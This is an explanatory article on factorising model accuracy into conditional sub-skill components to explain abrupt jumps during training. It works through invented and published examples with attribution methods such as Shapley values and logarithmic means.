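# Factorising model accuracy into sub-skill components to explain jumps during training

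## Accuracy during training, and why its jumps call for an explanation

Factorising accuracy is a way of studying what a machine-learning model learns, and when. Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers exactly right. During training, it often stays nearly level for a long time and then climbs steeply. The climb alone doesn't show what changed, so researchers split accuracy into meaningful components, such as "the answer is of the right kind" and "the answer is right, given that it is of the right kind", and check which of them moved. Most of this work so far concerns small networks and artificial tasks. Understanding when models gain new abilities also matters for large language models, because their developers would like to know what a model will soon be able to do.

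### How training produces an accuracy curve

A neural network is a large collection of simple computing units. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and passes on a single result. The weights determine what the network does. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, compare training a language model to a guessing game. The model guesses the next word of a text, the training program supplies the correct word, and the weights shift slightly to make that word more probable next time.

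Each such small shift is a training step. A step usually uses a batch of examples, and a full pass over the training data is an epoch. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, an epoch over 1,000 training examples in batches of 50 takes 20 steps.

Each training step aims to lower the loss, a continuous measure of error. For a model that chooses among a fixed set of answers, the usual loss on one question is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, 2.3 when *p* is 0.1, and 0 when *p* is 1. Accuracy would be useless for choosing the steps. It changes only when the model's top choice changes, so a tiny change in the weights nearly always leaves it unchanged and gives no information about which direction to adjust them.

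Most of the models discussed below are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the sequence use information from the other positions, with more weight on those that matter for the prediction. Each layer has several attention units, called heads, which run in parallel. The model then outputs a probability for each possible next token or each possible answer.

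A run is one training of a model from one random starting point with one set of training settings. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment of the run. TensorFlow's *Training checkpoints* defines it as holding the exact value of every parameter. The validation set is a collection of questions kept out of the training data. The model answers them during training, but UVA Research Computing's *Metrics and Training Techniques* notes that they have no effect on its parameters. Validation accuracy therefore measures how well the model handles questions it was not trained on, whereas accuracy on the training questions could come from memory alone.

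A researcher draws an accuracy curve by testing each checkpoint on the validation questions and plotting the share it answers correctly against the number of training steps. Accuracy is measured only at checkpoints, so the shape of a jump between two of them is unknown. The measurements are also somewhat noisy. With 1,000 validation questions and a true accuracy of 10%, a measured accuracy of 9% or 11% is unremarkable.

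### A plateau and a jump

Take an invented task. The model receives two numbers between 00 and 99 and has to give the last two digits of their sum, so that 47 and 85 call for 32. There are a hundred possible answers, and blind guessing gets 1% of them right. An invented run might go like this, with both measures taken on the validation set:

| Steps | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
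|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1% | 4% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 52% | 97% | 99% |
| Loss | 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The stretch from step 2,000 to step 5,000 is a plateau, and the next 2,000 steps are a jump. (There is an earlier rise as well, from 1% to 10%. On a chart that runs from 0 to 100% it hardly shows, though it is a tenfold improvement.)

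The literature has several names for this pattern. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, call it abrupt learning, and other researchers call it a breakthrough, a phase transition or emergence. But Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The jumps discussed here happen within a single training run, in a model whose size doesn't change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes the two by writing test ability as a function *A*(*t*) of the number *t* of training steps.

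A plateau does not necessarily mean that learning has ended. Google's glossary notes that loss can stay almost constant for many steps before it falls, which can give a false sense that training is complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, states that most transitions within a model are too small to show up in the overall loss curve, so a flat curve is no evidence that none took place.

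A single accuracy figure per checkpoint also doesn't show what the model can do at that checkpoint. The model would score 10% on the sums if it always got the last digit right and guessed the first. It would also score 10% if it solved only the sums whose second number ends in zero, which make up a tenth of the total. Similarly, at step 6,000, where accuracy is 52%, the model may have mastered most of the sums that need no carrying and hardly any of the rest, or it may have narrowed every sum to two candidates and be picking between them at random.

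### Three explanations of a jump

The simplest explanation is that the model acquired one new ability within a short time. On this account, it could work out only the last digit of a sum before step 5,000, and by step 7,000 it could work out the first digit too. Accuracy jumped because the model itself changed just as abruptly.

The jump might instead come from several gradual gains that combine. To get the first digit, the model has to add the digits in the tens column and include any carry. Suppose it does each of these correctly 30% of the time at first and 90% of the time later, and that the errors are independent. The share of sums in which both go right then rises from 9% to 81%, more steeply than either ability. Something similar can happen inside the network, where many parts each add slightly to the score of the right answer until it overtakes the score of a wrong one. Barez and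 colleagues warn that a sharp change in accuracy does not imply an abrupt change in any individual part of a model.

The third possibility is that the scoring rule hid progress until the jump. Accuracy gives full credit for an exactly right answer and none for anything else. In the invented run, the loss falls from 2.3 to 1.7 over the plateau, so the typical probability of the right answer rises from about 10% to about 18%. If a wrong answer is still more probable, the model gives that one and the score does not change. When the right answer then becomes the most probable one on many questions in quick succession, accuracy rises sharply, although the probabilities may have changed smoothly throughout. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the main challenge to claims of sudden abilities, but how many reported jumps it explains is still disputed.

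More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A model may improve gradually at two skills and abruptly at a third, under a scoring rule that exaggerates all three changes. A loss that falls during the plateau shows that something was changing, but it fits both the second and third explanations. It also fits the first if the loss is falling for an unrelated reason, such as better-calibrated confidence on sums that the model still gets wrong.

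The choice between these explanations matters in practice to anyone who has to forecast or monitor what models can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists sudden gains in specific capabilities among the difficulties of planning for AI, and notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these gains are. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, treats the lack of advance notice of new abilities in the largest models as a safety problem. Developers can test checkpoints for dangerous abilities during training, but Barez and colleagues argue that if an ability can appear within a small amount of further training, finding none at an intermediate checkpoint offers limited assurance about the finished model.

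How much warning is possible depends on what causes the jump. If the scoring rule causes it, a continuous measure such as the probability of the right answer should show the ability developing beforehand. If several gradual gains combine to cause it, someone would have to identify and track each one, and could then estimate when the slowest will be good enough. A single abrupt acquisition is harder to anticipate, because there may or may not be an earlier change inside the network to watch for. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a theoretical analysis of how a single attention head comes to copy earlier tokens as the amount of training data grows, finds both possibilities. With the form of attention that ordinary transformers use, the theory predicts a discontinuous switch with no signal beforehand. With a simplified, linear form, growing fluctuations precede the first change, and copying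 then develops gradually enough to track. The analysis covers one head under simplifying assumptions, so it is weak evidence about large models, but it does show that watching for early signs is not guaranteed to work.

### Splitting the score

It is therefore worth replacing the single number with several. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that many breakthroughs go unnoticed because the usual curve averages all variation into one value per checkpoint. There are three ways to undo some of this averaging, and the sums can illustrate each.

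One can split accuracy by conditions that the answer meets. For example, the first share could be the fraction of answers that end in the right digit, and the second the fraction of those that are entirely right. Suppose that in the invented run the first share rises from 10% to 100% by step 2,000 and stays there, while the second stays at about 10% until step 5,000 and then climbs to 99%. Multiplying the two gives the accuracy at every checkpoint, and the jump comes entirely from the second share. A condition can also concern the answer as a whole, such as being within five of the correct sum. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) uses a split of this kind on Alchemy, a puzzle about potions that transform stones.

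Splitting by parts of the answer means scoring the first digit and the last digit separately, each over all the questions. Gopalani and Hu score answers this way because a model on a plateau may already get the easier parts right. The part scores alone do not determine the accuracy. If each digit is right 60% of the time, the share of answers with both digits right can range from 20% to 60%, depending on how often the errors fall on the same questions.

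Another way to split accuracy is to group the sums and score each answer as a whole. With numbers drawn at random, 55% of the sums need no carry from the last column and 45% do. An accuracy of 90% on the first group and 6% on the second gives 52% overall, because overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by group size. A researcher can choose the groups in advance, as here, or look for questions on which the model improves at the same time, as Kangaslahti and colleagues do.

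A component is any part into which one of these methods splits a score, whether the parts multiply or add. It can be computed from the model's answers. A sub-skill is the ability that a component is supposed to measure, so identifying one requires interpretation. For example, if every answer ends in the right digit, the last-digit component is 100%, but that doesn't establish whether the network has a separate ability to work out last digits, one it could keep while losing the rest.

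Components are most informative when they correspond to a latent property of the task, meaning a fact about its structure that the model must infer because it is never told. For example, the last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and using this fact narrows a hundred possible answers to ten. A rise in the first component suggests that the model has learned this, or at least behaves as if it had.

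A stage is a stretch of training named after the component that rises during it. In the invented run, the first 2,000 steps would be the last-digit stage, and steps 5,000 to 7,000 would be the first-digit stage. The names depend on the split. A researcher who sorted the same sums by carrying might have divided the run into a "no-carry" stage and a "carry" stage.

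## Accuracy as a product of conditional probabilities

Splitting accuracy by conditions on the answer is simplest when each condition is a stricter version of the one before. Suppose a model looks at photographs and names the city in each. Let A be the event that the named city is on the right continent, B that it is in the right country, and C that it is the right city. Every answer that meets C also meets B, and every answer that meets B also meets A. Events like these are nested, which mathematicians write as C ⊂ B ⊂ A. Accuracy is P(C), the probability of the narrowest event, and it is the product of three factors:

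P(C) = P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|A and B)

The vertical bar means "given". P(B|A) is the share of answers with the right country among the answers with the right continent.

### Why the product equals the accuracy

By definition, P(B|A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Nesting makes "A and B" the same event as B, so P(B|A) = P(B)/P(A). For the same reason, P(C|A and B) = P(C)/P(B). The product is then

P(A) · P(B)/P(A) · P(C)/P(B) = P(C)

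because P(A) and P(B) cancel. Nothing in this requires the conditions to be independent of one another, as some other products of scores do. The algebra also works for any nested chain, however meaningless, so the choice of events has to come from the structure of the task.

Demographers have used such chains for decades. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, cites a study of teenage women who have a child outside marriage. The share of teenage women who do so is the share who are single, times the share of single women who are sexually active, times the share of those who become pregnant, times the share of those pregnancies that end in a live birth.

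The product underestimates accuracy if an answer can meet C without meeting B. Suppose a model fills in continent (A), country (B) and city (C) as separate fields, and accuracy depends only on the city. The model gets 30 of 100 cities right but gives the wrong country for 6 of those 30. Its accuracy is 30%, but the product is at most 24%, because the chain rule gives the probability that all three conditions hold together.

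A milder problem arises if C lies inside both A and B but B does not lie inside A. Let B now be the event that the named city and the real one are both coastal or both inland. The identity holds with A and B in either order, but the factors differ. If 60% of answers meet A, 70% meet B and 50% meet both, the first two factors are 0.60 and 0.83 with A first, and 0.70 and 0.71 with B first. Both orders are valid, so a researcher who reports only one has made a choice that the task does not determine.

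(Even continents and countries need some care. Vladivostok is the right country for a photograph of Moscow but arguably the wrong continent. Assigning each country to a single continent restores the nesting.)

### Counting the factors

To compute the factors at a checkpoint, a researcher runs the model on the validation photographs, looks up the country and continent of each city it names, and counts how many answers meet each condition. Here are invented counts for 1,000 photographs at two checkpoints, one on each side of a jump:

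| | Right continent | Right country | Right city | Continent factor | Country factor | City factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 400 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| After | 900 | 540 | 405 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.405 |

Each factor is one count divided by the count before it, so the city factor after the jump is 405/540 = 0.75. When the measured factors are multiplied, the counts cancel just as the probabilities do, so the product equals the measured accuracy exactly, regardless of sampling error.

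The set of questions used to compute a conditional factor can change from one checkpoint to the next. Before the jump, the city factor covers the 400 photographs that the model placed in the right country. Afterwards it covers 540, and the added photographs may be harder. If the model still got the same 100 cities right among the original 400 but only 14 among the 140 new photographs, the city factor would fall from 25% to 21% even though the model had lost no correct answers. One check is to compute the factor at both checkpoints using only the photographs that the model placed in the right country both times.

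### Chance levels

A city factor of 0.25 might mean that the model can tell cities apart fairly well or not at all, depending on how many cities were still possible. Suppose the answer list has 160 cities, with five continents, eight countries per continent and four cities per country. A model that guesses evenly among the remaining options at each step would have a continent factor of 1/5, a country factor of 1/8 and a city factor of 1/4.

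Before the jump, the country factor of 0.50 is four times its chance level. The city factor of 0.25 is exactly at chance, so there is no sign yet that the model can distinguish cities within a country. If each country had twenty cities, a city factor of 0.25 would be five times chance.

Computing (factor − chance)/(1 − chance) puts the factors on a common scale, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The city factor then goes from 0 to 0.67 and the country factor from 0.43 to 0.54. These rescaled values no longer multiply to the accuracy, so they are useful for interpreting the factors but can't be used to divide a jump in accuracy between them.

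If countries differ in their number of cities, the chance level is the average of 1/n over the questions that reached that condition, where n is the number of cities left open. If half of those questions leave two cities open and half leave ten, the chance level is (1/2 + 1/10)/2 = 30%. Dividing one by the average number of cities left open, six, would wrongly give 17%.

Chance levels can vary considerably within one experiment, as they do in Alchemy, the potion puzzle mentioned earlier. Each puzzle has eight stones at the corners of a cube, and each potion moves a stone along an edge. In one task, the model has to work out where a sequence of potions leads. Saha and colleagues define one condition as naming a stone that a sequence of that length could reach. The chance level is 37.5% for two or four potions, which can lead to three of the eight stones, and 50% for three or five potions,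 which can lead to four. A factor of 45% would therefore be slightly above chance for two potions and slightly below it for three.

Chance levels also help explain the height of a plateau. In another Alchemy task, accuracy stayed at 12.5% for a long time. By then the model always named one of the puzzle's eight stones, but it was guessing both which four of them the potion could lead to and which of those four was correct. This gives an expected accuracy of 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 12.5%.

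A factor can fall below chance while the model is learning something useful, because the model's guesses are often uneven. In a third task, Saha and colleagues withheld every example of one pair of potions. This split the cube into two halves of four stones each, and the correct answer was always in the half without the starting stone. The factor for choosing the correct half fell below its chance level of 50% between about epoch 100 and epoch 200, while the factor for choosing the exact stone, given the correct half, was rising.

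Their explanation is that the model had begun to pick stones next to the starting stone. Two of each stone's three neighbours are in the wrong half, and the third is the right answer. A model that chose evenly among the three would have a "right half" factor of 1/3 and an "exact stone" factor of 1. Its accuracy would be 1/3, compared with 1/8 if it guessed evenly among all eight stones. So a single change in behaviour can lower one factor and raise another, and someone who saw only the falling factor would conclude that the model was getting worse.

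### Noise in the late factors

Early in training, few answers meet the earlier conditions, so the later factors are estimated from small samples. If the model is still guessing among all 160 cities, only about 25 of the 1,000 answers will name the right country, and the city factor is calculated from those 25. Three more lucky guesses among them would raise the city factor from 24% to 36%, while accuracy would rise from 0.6% to 0.9%, a change too small to notice on a chart.

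The usual standard error of a share *f* based on *n* answers is √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends about twice this on either side of *f*. Here *n* is the number of answers that met the previous condition, not the size of the validation set. Estimating a city factor of 0.25 to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 answers with the right country. At the start of training, when only one answer in forty has the right country, this would take more than 11,000 photographs.

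For small counts, the simple formula is unreliable. If none of 5 answers is right, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the factor were certainly zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, behaves better. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[*f* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 0 right out of 5, this runs from 0% to 43%. The city factor in the example gets the following intervals:

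| Moment | Right city / right country | City factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 6 / 25 | 24% | 11% to 43% |
| Before the jump | 100 / 400 | 25% | 21% to 29% |
| After the jump | 405 / 540 | 75% | 71% to 78% |

The rise across the jump is far larger than the noise. An apparent rise or fall near the start of training could easily be noise, so it makes sense to leave a factor off the chart until its denominator is large enough. If the denominator is zero, the factor is undefined.

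Both formulas treat the answers as independent, which often understates the uncertainty. Ten photographs of the same square in Prague, for example, are not ten independent tests. The Alchemy validation set has about 157 puzzles, each with several questions, and a model that misreads a puzzle may get all of its questions wrong. The bootstrap is a safer method. The researcher draws whole puzzles (or whole cities) at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, then recomputes the factors, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Drawing the same sample for both checkpoints also gives an interval for the change in a factor, or for its share of the jump.

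These intervals cover only the choice of validation questions. They don't show how much the factors would differ in another run.

### Sharing a jump among the factors

Accuracy in the city example rose by 30.5 percentage points, from 10% to 40.5%, a 4.05-fold increase. The city factor tripled while the others rose modestly, so it clearly accounts for most of the increase, but its exact share is hard to quantify.

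Logarithms give one answer directly, because they turn a product into a sum:

ln 4.05 = ln(0.90/0.80) + ln(0.60/0.50) + ln(0.75/0.25)

1.399 = 0.118 + 0.182 + 1.099

The shares are about 8% for the continent factor, 13% for the country factor and 79% for the city factor. They always add up to 100%, and the order of the terms doesn't affect them. But the logarithmic scale measures proportional growth, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%, although the second change adds forty times as many right answers.

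To divide the 30.5 points themselves, one could change the factors from their old values to their new ones, one at a time, and credit each with the rise that follows. If the city factor changes first, accuracy goes from 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25 to 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75, a gain of 20 points. If it changes last, the other two factors are already at their new values, and the gain is 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 27 points. All six orders account for the full jump, but they divide it differently:

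| Order of change | Continent (points) | Country (points) | City (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, country, city | 1.25 | 2.25 | 27.0 |
| Continent, city, country | 1.25 | 6.75 | 22.5 |
| Country, continent, city | 1.5 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
| Country, city, continent | 4.5 | 2.0 | 24.0 |
| City, continent, country | 3.75 | 6.75 | 20.0 |
| City, country, continent | 4.5 | 6.0 | 20.0 |

The disagreement comes from gains that occur only when several factors rise together. If *x* and *y* both increase, their product grows by *y*Δ*x* + *x*Δ*y* + Δ*x*Δ*y*, where Δ stands for a change. The last term belongs to neither factor alone. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021), which covers the same problem in economics, notes that one-at-a-time methods assign all of this joint effect to one factor or the other, depending on the order.

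Bankers face this problem when a forecast of loan losses turns out wrong, because the expected loss on a loan is the amount at risk times the probability of default times the share lost in a default. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes two remedies, both of which also apply to accuracy.

One remedy is to convert the logarithmic shares back into points. *Decomposition analysis* (de Boer and Rodrigues, 2019) defines the logarithmic mean of two different positive numbers *a* and *b* as (*a* − *b*)/ln(*a*/*b*). For the two accuracies, it is 0.305/1.399 = 0.218. Multiplying each factor's logarithmic change by 0.218 gives about 2.6 points for the continent factor, 4.0 for the country factor and 24.0 for the city factor, which add up to the whole jump apart from rounding. The conversion changes only the units, so the shares are still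 8%, 13% and 79%.

The other remedy is to average over all the orders, which gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. In the table, the averages are 2.8, 4.3 and 23.4 points, or 9%, 14% and 77% of the jump. With three factors there is no need to list the orders. Das Gupta's manual has an equivalent formula, which for the city factor is

(*c*′ − *c*) × [(*ab* + *a*′*b*′)/3 + (*a*′*b* + *ab*′)/6]

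where *a*, *b* and *c* are the old values of the continent, country and city factors and the primes mark the new ones. The old and new pairs get a weight of 1/3 because the city factor comes first in two of the six orders and last in another two.

Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this average combines. The contributions add up to the total, the order of the factors doesn't matter, a factor that never affects the result has a contribution of zero, and each factor's contribution to the sum of two results is the sum of its contributions to each.

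The two remedies usually agree closely, as they do here, but not when a factor starts near zero. Suppose the city factor had risen from 0 to 0.75. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and the standard fix, which de Boer and Rodrigues also mention, is to replace zero with a tiny positive number. With 0.001, the city factor gets 96% of the jump, and its share approaches 100% as the replacement gets smaller. The Shapley value needs no such fix and gives the city factor 87%. The logarithmic share in such cases depends partly on an arbitrary constant, so the Shapley value seems the better choice.

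A factor's Shapley value can depend slightly on how the other factors are grouped. Merging the continent and country factors into a single "right country" factor changes the city factor's contribution from 23.4 to 23.5 points, although the city factor itself is unchanged. Logarithmic-mean weights don't have this problem.

Both methods need a value for every factor at the earlier checkpoint, but a factor has none if no answer met the previous condition. Mei and Lin have the same problem with loans that never defaulted, because nobody can observe the share that would have been lost. They set the missing value equal to the forecast, so it contributes nothing to the gap. The equivalent here would be to give the factor its later value at both checkpoints. The factor would then get no credit for the jump, even if the model had improved at that condition, so a better option is to start from a later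 checkpoint at which enough answers meet the previous condition.

Averaging also discards information. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026), which discusses a related method for comparing two groups, argues that an average can hide the fact that different orders give an effect opposite signs. The sign can't change this way in a single product of positive factors, because each contribution has the same sign as the change in its factor. Reporting the range next to the average can still be useful, as in "23 points, between 20 and 27 depending on the order".

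A division that adds up perfectly isn't necessarily the right one. Muller (2006) makes this point about methods for splitting changes in energy use and emissions, and proposes testing them in simulations where the exact answer is known. Logarithmic-mean weights seemed to perform best in those tests. In a training run, the exact answer depends on the path the factors took between the two checkpoints, and saving more checkpoints reveals more of that path. If the continent and country factors had finished rising before the city factor moved, the order "continent, country, city" matches what happened, and the city factor's 27 points describe the run better than any average. If all three rose together, one can divide each short interval separately and add up the results. The joint effects shrink as the intervals get shorter, so the order matters less.

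A factor's share of an improvement can be negative. In the Alchemy task with the withheld potions, a model that went from guessing among all eight stones to guessing among the three neighbours would improve its accuracy from 1/8 to 1/3. On the logarithmic scale, the "exact stone" factor would get 141% of this rise and the "right half" factor −41%. In such cases, Das Gupta advises reading the effects themselves and ignoring the percentage for a negative one. Das Gupta also warns that an effect in this sense need not be a cause, since hidden forces behind the factors may produce the numbers. In the Alchemy example, both shares come from the model's habit of guessing among the three neighbours.

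### Averages over runs

Researchers usually train several runs and average the results. The identity holds within each run, but it generally fails for the averages. Suppose two runs of the city model are at the same training step, and one has made the jump while the other has not:

| | Continent factor | Country factor | City factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.405 |
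| Run 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.2525 |

The averaged factors multiply to 0.234, but the average accuracy is 0.2525. For two factors, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. If runs with a high value for one factor tend to have a high value for the other, the covariance is positive and the product of the averages is too low, as it is here. If they tend to have a low value for the other, the covariance is negative and the product of the averages is too high.

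This affects how to read published charts. Saha and colleagues trained each Alchemy task from three random starting points and plotted the individual runs in light colours and their mean in a darker one. Each run's light curves multiply to that run's accuracy, but the dark curves need not multiply to the mean accuracy. The discrepancy is likely to be largest around a jump, when some runs have jumped and others haven't.

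Pooling the counts restores the identity. The two runs together gave 2,000 answers, of which 1,700 had the right continent, 940 the right country and 505 the right city. The pooled factors are 0.85, 0.553 and 0.537, and their product is 0.2525. However, pooling gives more weight in the later factors to a run in which more answers meet the earlier conditions, which is why the pooled city factor is above the simple average of 0.50.

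Dividing a jump using averaged factors causes the same problem. Suppose that at an earlier checkpoint both runs had the factors run 2 has now. Average accuracy has since risen by 15.25 points, but the product of the averaged factors has risen by only 13.4, so the contributions would add up to the wrong total. Mei and Lin, whose forecasts average many simulated futures, avoid this by dividing the gap within each simulation and then averaging the contributions. Their method attributes 23.4 points to the city factor in run 1 and none in run 2, an average of 11.7 of the 15.25 points.

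## Answers with several parts: when smooth gains look like jumps

The continent, country and city conditions narrow down a single answer. In other tasks the answer has several parts, such as the digits of a sum or the fields of a form, and counts as correct only if every part is right. Joint accuracy, the share of answers with every part right, can then climb steeply while accuracy on each part improves at a steady pace.

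### The product of independent parts

If the parts are independent, the conditional probabilities in the chain rule are just the parts' own accuracies, and joint accuracy is their product. If each of the *k* parts also has the same accuracy *p*, then

joint accuracy = *p*ᵏ

For ten parts, this gives:

| Accuracy of each part | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
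| Joint accuracy | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

For an answer with ten parts, improving accuracy on every part from 50% to 70% barely changes joint accuracy, while improving it from 90% to 99% raises joint accuracy by just over 55 points. With *k* parts, each with accuracy *p*, the slope of joint accuracy with respect to *p* is *kp*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. An extra percentage point on each of ten parts therefore adds about 0.02 points of joint accuracy when *p* is 0.50 and about 6 points when *p* is 0.95.

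The formula can also be used backwards to judge a jump, since the *k*-th root of the joint accuracy is the accuracy each part would need. If joint accuracy on ten-part answers goes from 10% to 90%, the parts have gone from 79% to 99%. Suppose they improve at a constant speed, from 50% to 100% over 10,000 steps. The climb in joint accuracy from 10% to 90% then takes about 3,900 steps, which is steep but not sudden. If it took only 200 steps, the parts themselves must have sped up, and multiplication can't be the whole explanation.

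Answers with more parts become reliable later, but how much later depends on how the last errors disappear. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, consider a part whose error rate falls in proportion to 1/λ^α, where λ is a measure of scale. Joint accuracy on *k* such parts then passes a high threshold at a scale about *k*^(1/α) times larger. If λ is the number of training steps and α is 1, ten parts take about ten times as long as one. If α is 0.5, they take about a hundred times as long. (The formula is an upper limit. For an error rate of 1/λ and a threshold of 90%, it puts the crossing for ten parts at λ = 100, and the exact value is just over 95.)

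The delay is much shorter in a model by Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. At every step, the learner has a fixed chance *q* of acquiring each of *n* abilities, independently of the others, and it never forgets one. The chance that it has all of them by step *t* is

(1 − (1 − *q*)ᵗ)ⁿ

With *q* = 1%, the learner has a 50% chance of having acquired one ability by step 69, ten by step 269 and a hundred by about step 495. In this model, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of abilities.

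### Parts that depend on one another

Without independence, the accuracies of the parts fix only a range for the joint accuracy, as in the example of the two digits at the start. It can't exceed the accuracy of the weakest part, because every fully right answer has that part right. It also can't be lower than

1 − (the sum of the parts' error rates)

or zero, if this is negative. Joint accuracy is lowest when no two errors fall in the same answer, so that each error spoils a different one. Here is the range for ten parts of equal accuracy:

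| Accuracy of each part | Lowest joint accuracy | If independent | Highest joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A researcher who knows only that each part is right 90% of the time therefore knows very little about the joint accuracy and has to measure it.

The gap between the measured joint accuracy and the product of the parts' accuracies shows whether errors tend to occur in the same answers. For two parts, the gap equals the covariance between getting one right and getting the other right. For more parts, the chain rule gives the ratio of joint accuracy to the product. Each part contributes a factor equal to its accuracy when the earlier parts are right divided by its overall accuracy, and the ratio is the product of these factors. If joint accuracy is above the product, success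 on the earlier parts goes, on balance, with success on the later ones, and the errors are concentrated in fewer answers than if the parts were independent. A joint accuracy below the product means that the errors are spread over more answers.

A positive gap can come entirely from mixing easy and hard questions, so it doesn't show that the parts share a skill. Suppose each question has ten parts. On the easy half of the questions, every part is always right. On the hard half, each part is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, so all ten are right on about 11% of those questions. Each part's average accuracy is 90%, and the product of the ten accuracies is about 35%. The joint accuracy is (100% + 11%)/2, or about 55%.

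Researchers sometimes raise the average accuracy of the parts to the power *k* and leave out the separate values. This estimate is never below the true product and can be well above it when the parts differ. With two parts at 100% and 50%, the product is 50%, but the square of the average is 56%.

### A measured case: running parities

In *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning*, Ma (2026) tracked joint accuracy and the accuracy of the parts in the same runs. The model receives eleven bits and must report, after each bit, whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). For a string that begins 1011, the reports begin 1, 1, 0, 1. The answer also includes a report before the first bit, which is always 0, so only eleven of its twelve bits require learning. A model that guessed those eleven would get one string in 2,048 fully right.

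Ma trained 16 small transformers on the same 1,280 examples for 600 epochs, varying only the starting weights and the batch order. Each was tested on all 2,048 possible strings. Nearly half of these strings also occurred in the training data, so the scores partly reflect memorization. In related runs, though, accuracy on the training strings and on unseen ones passed 80% at almost the same epoch.

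All 16 runs reached a joint accuracy of 80%, the earliest at epoch 65 and the latest at epoch 337. Ma aligned the runs at the epoch when each reached 80%. Twenty epochs before that point, the average output bit was right 88.6% of the time, while joint accuracy was 39.4%. Twelve independent bits, each with an accuracy of 88.6%, would give a joint accuracy of only 23%. Some of this gap may come from averaging over runs, but Ma also multiplied the accuracies of the twelve bits and found the product was below the measured joint accuracy near the 80% crossing.

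In a larger comparison of 310 runs and 37,200 checkpoints, average bit accuracy raised to the twelfth power had a correlation of 0.989 with joint accuracy, but joint accuracy was 3.3 percentage points higher on average. Assuming independence is therefore a good approximation for this task, though it slightly underestimates joint accuracy. The underestimate likely arises because each running parity builds on the one before, so a mistake partway through tends to spoil the rest of the answer.

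The parts had improved well before the crossing, as the product account predicts. But by then joint accuracy, at 39.4%, was also about 800 times the guessing rate. In a run that Ma shows in detail, the average bit accuracy also moved in jumps, though smaller ones. A convolutional network improved gradually on the same task under the same all-or-nothing score, although it had more training examples in the run shown. All-or-nothing scoring made the transformers' rise steeper, but their underlying progress was already uneven.

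After first reaching 80% accuracy, all 16 runs fell below 50% and later climbed back above 80%. Among 1,200 runs that Ma followed for 150 epochs, only 12% reached 80% and never fell below 50% afterwards. A bit-by-bit analysis of eight runs showed that errors appeared first in the parities of the longest stretches, and that shorter stretches recovered before longer ones.

All-or-nothing scoring magnifies such losses as well as gains. With ten parts, a fall from 99% to 90% on each part lowers joint accuracy from 90% to 35%. Ma made the falls rarer by reducing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, once a run had reached 80%. In 84 matched pairs of runs, 56 runs with a constant rate fell below 50%, compared with 29 runs with a reduced rate. A high score at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep the skill.

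### The dispute over scoring rules

The argument about scoring began with comparisons between models of different sizes. In 2022, the developers of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, noticed that some abrupt improvements disappeared under measures that give partial credit. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued more generally that abilities appear to emerge because of the researcher's choice of measure, and that the models' behaviour itself changes smoothly with size.

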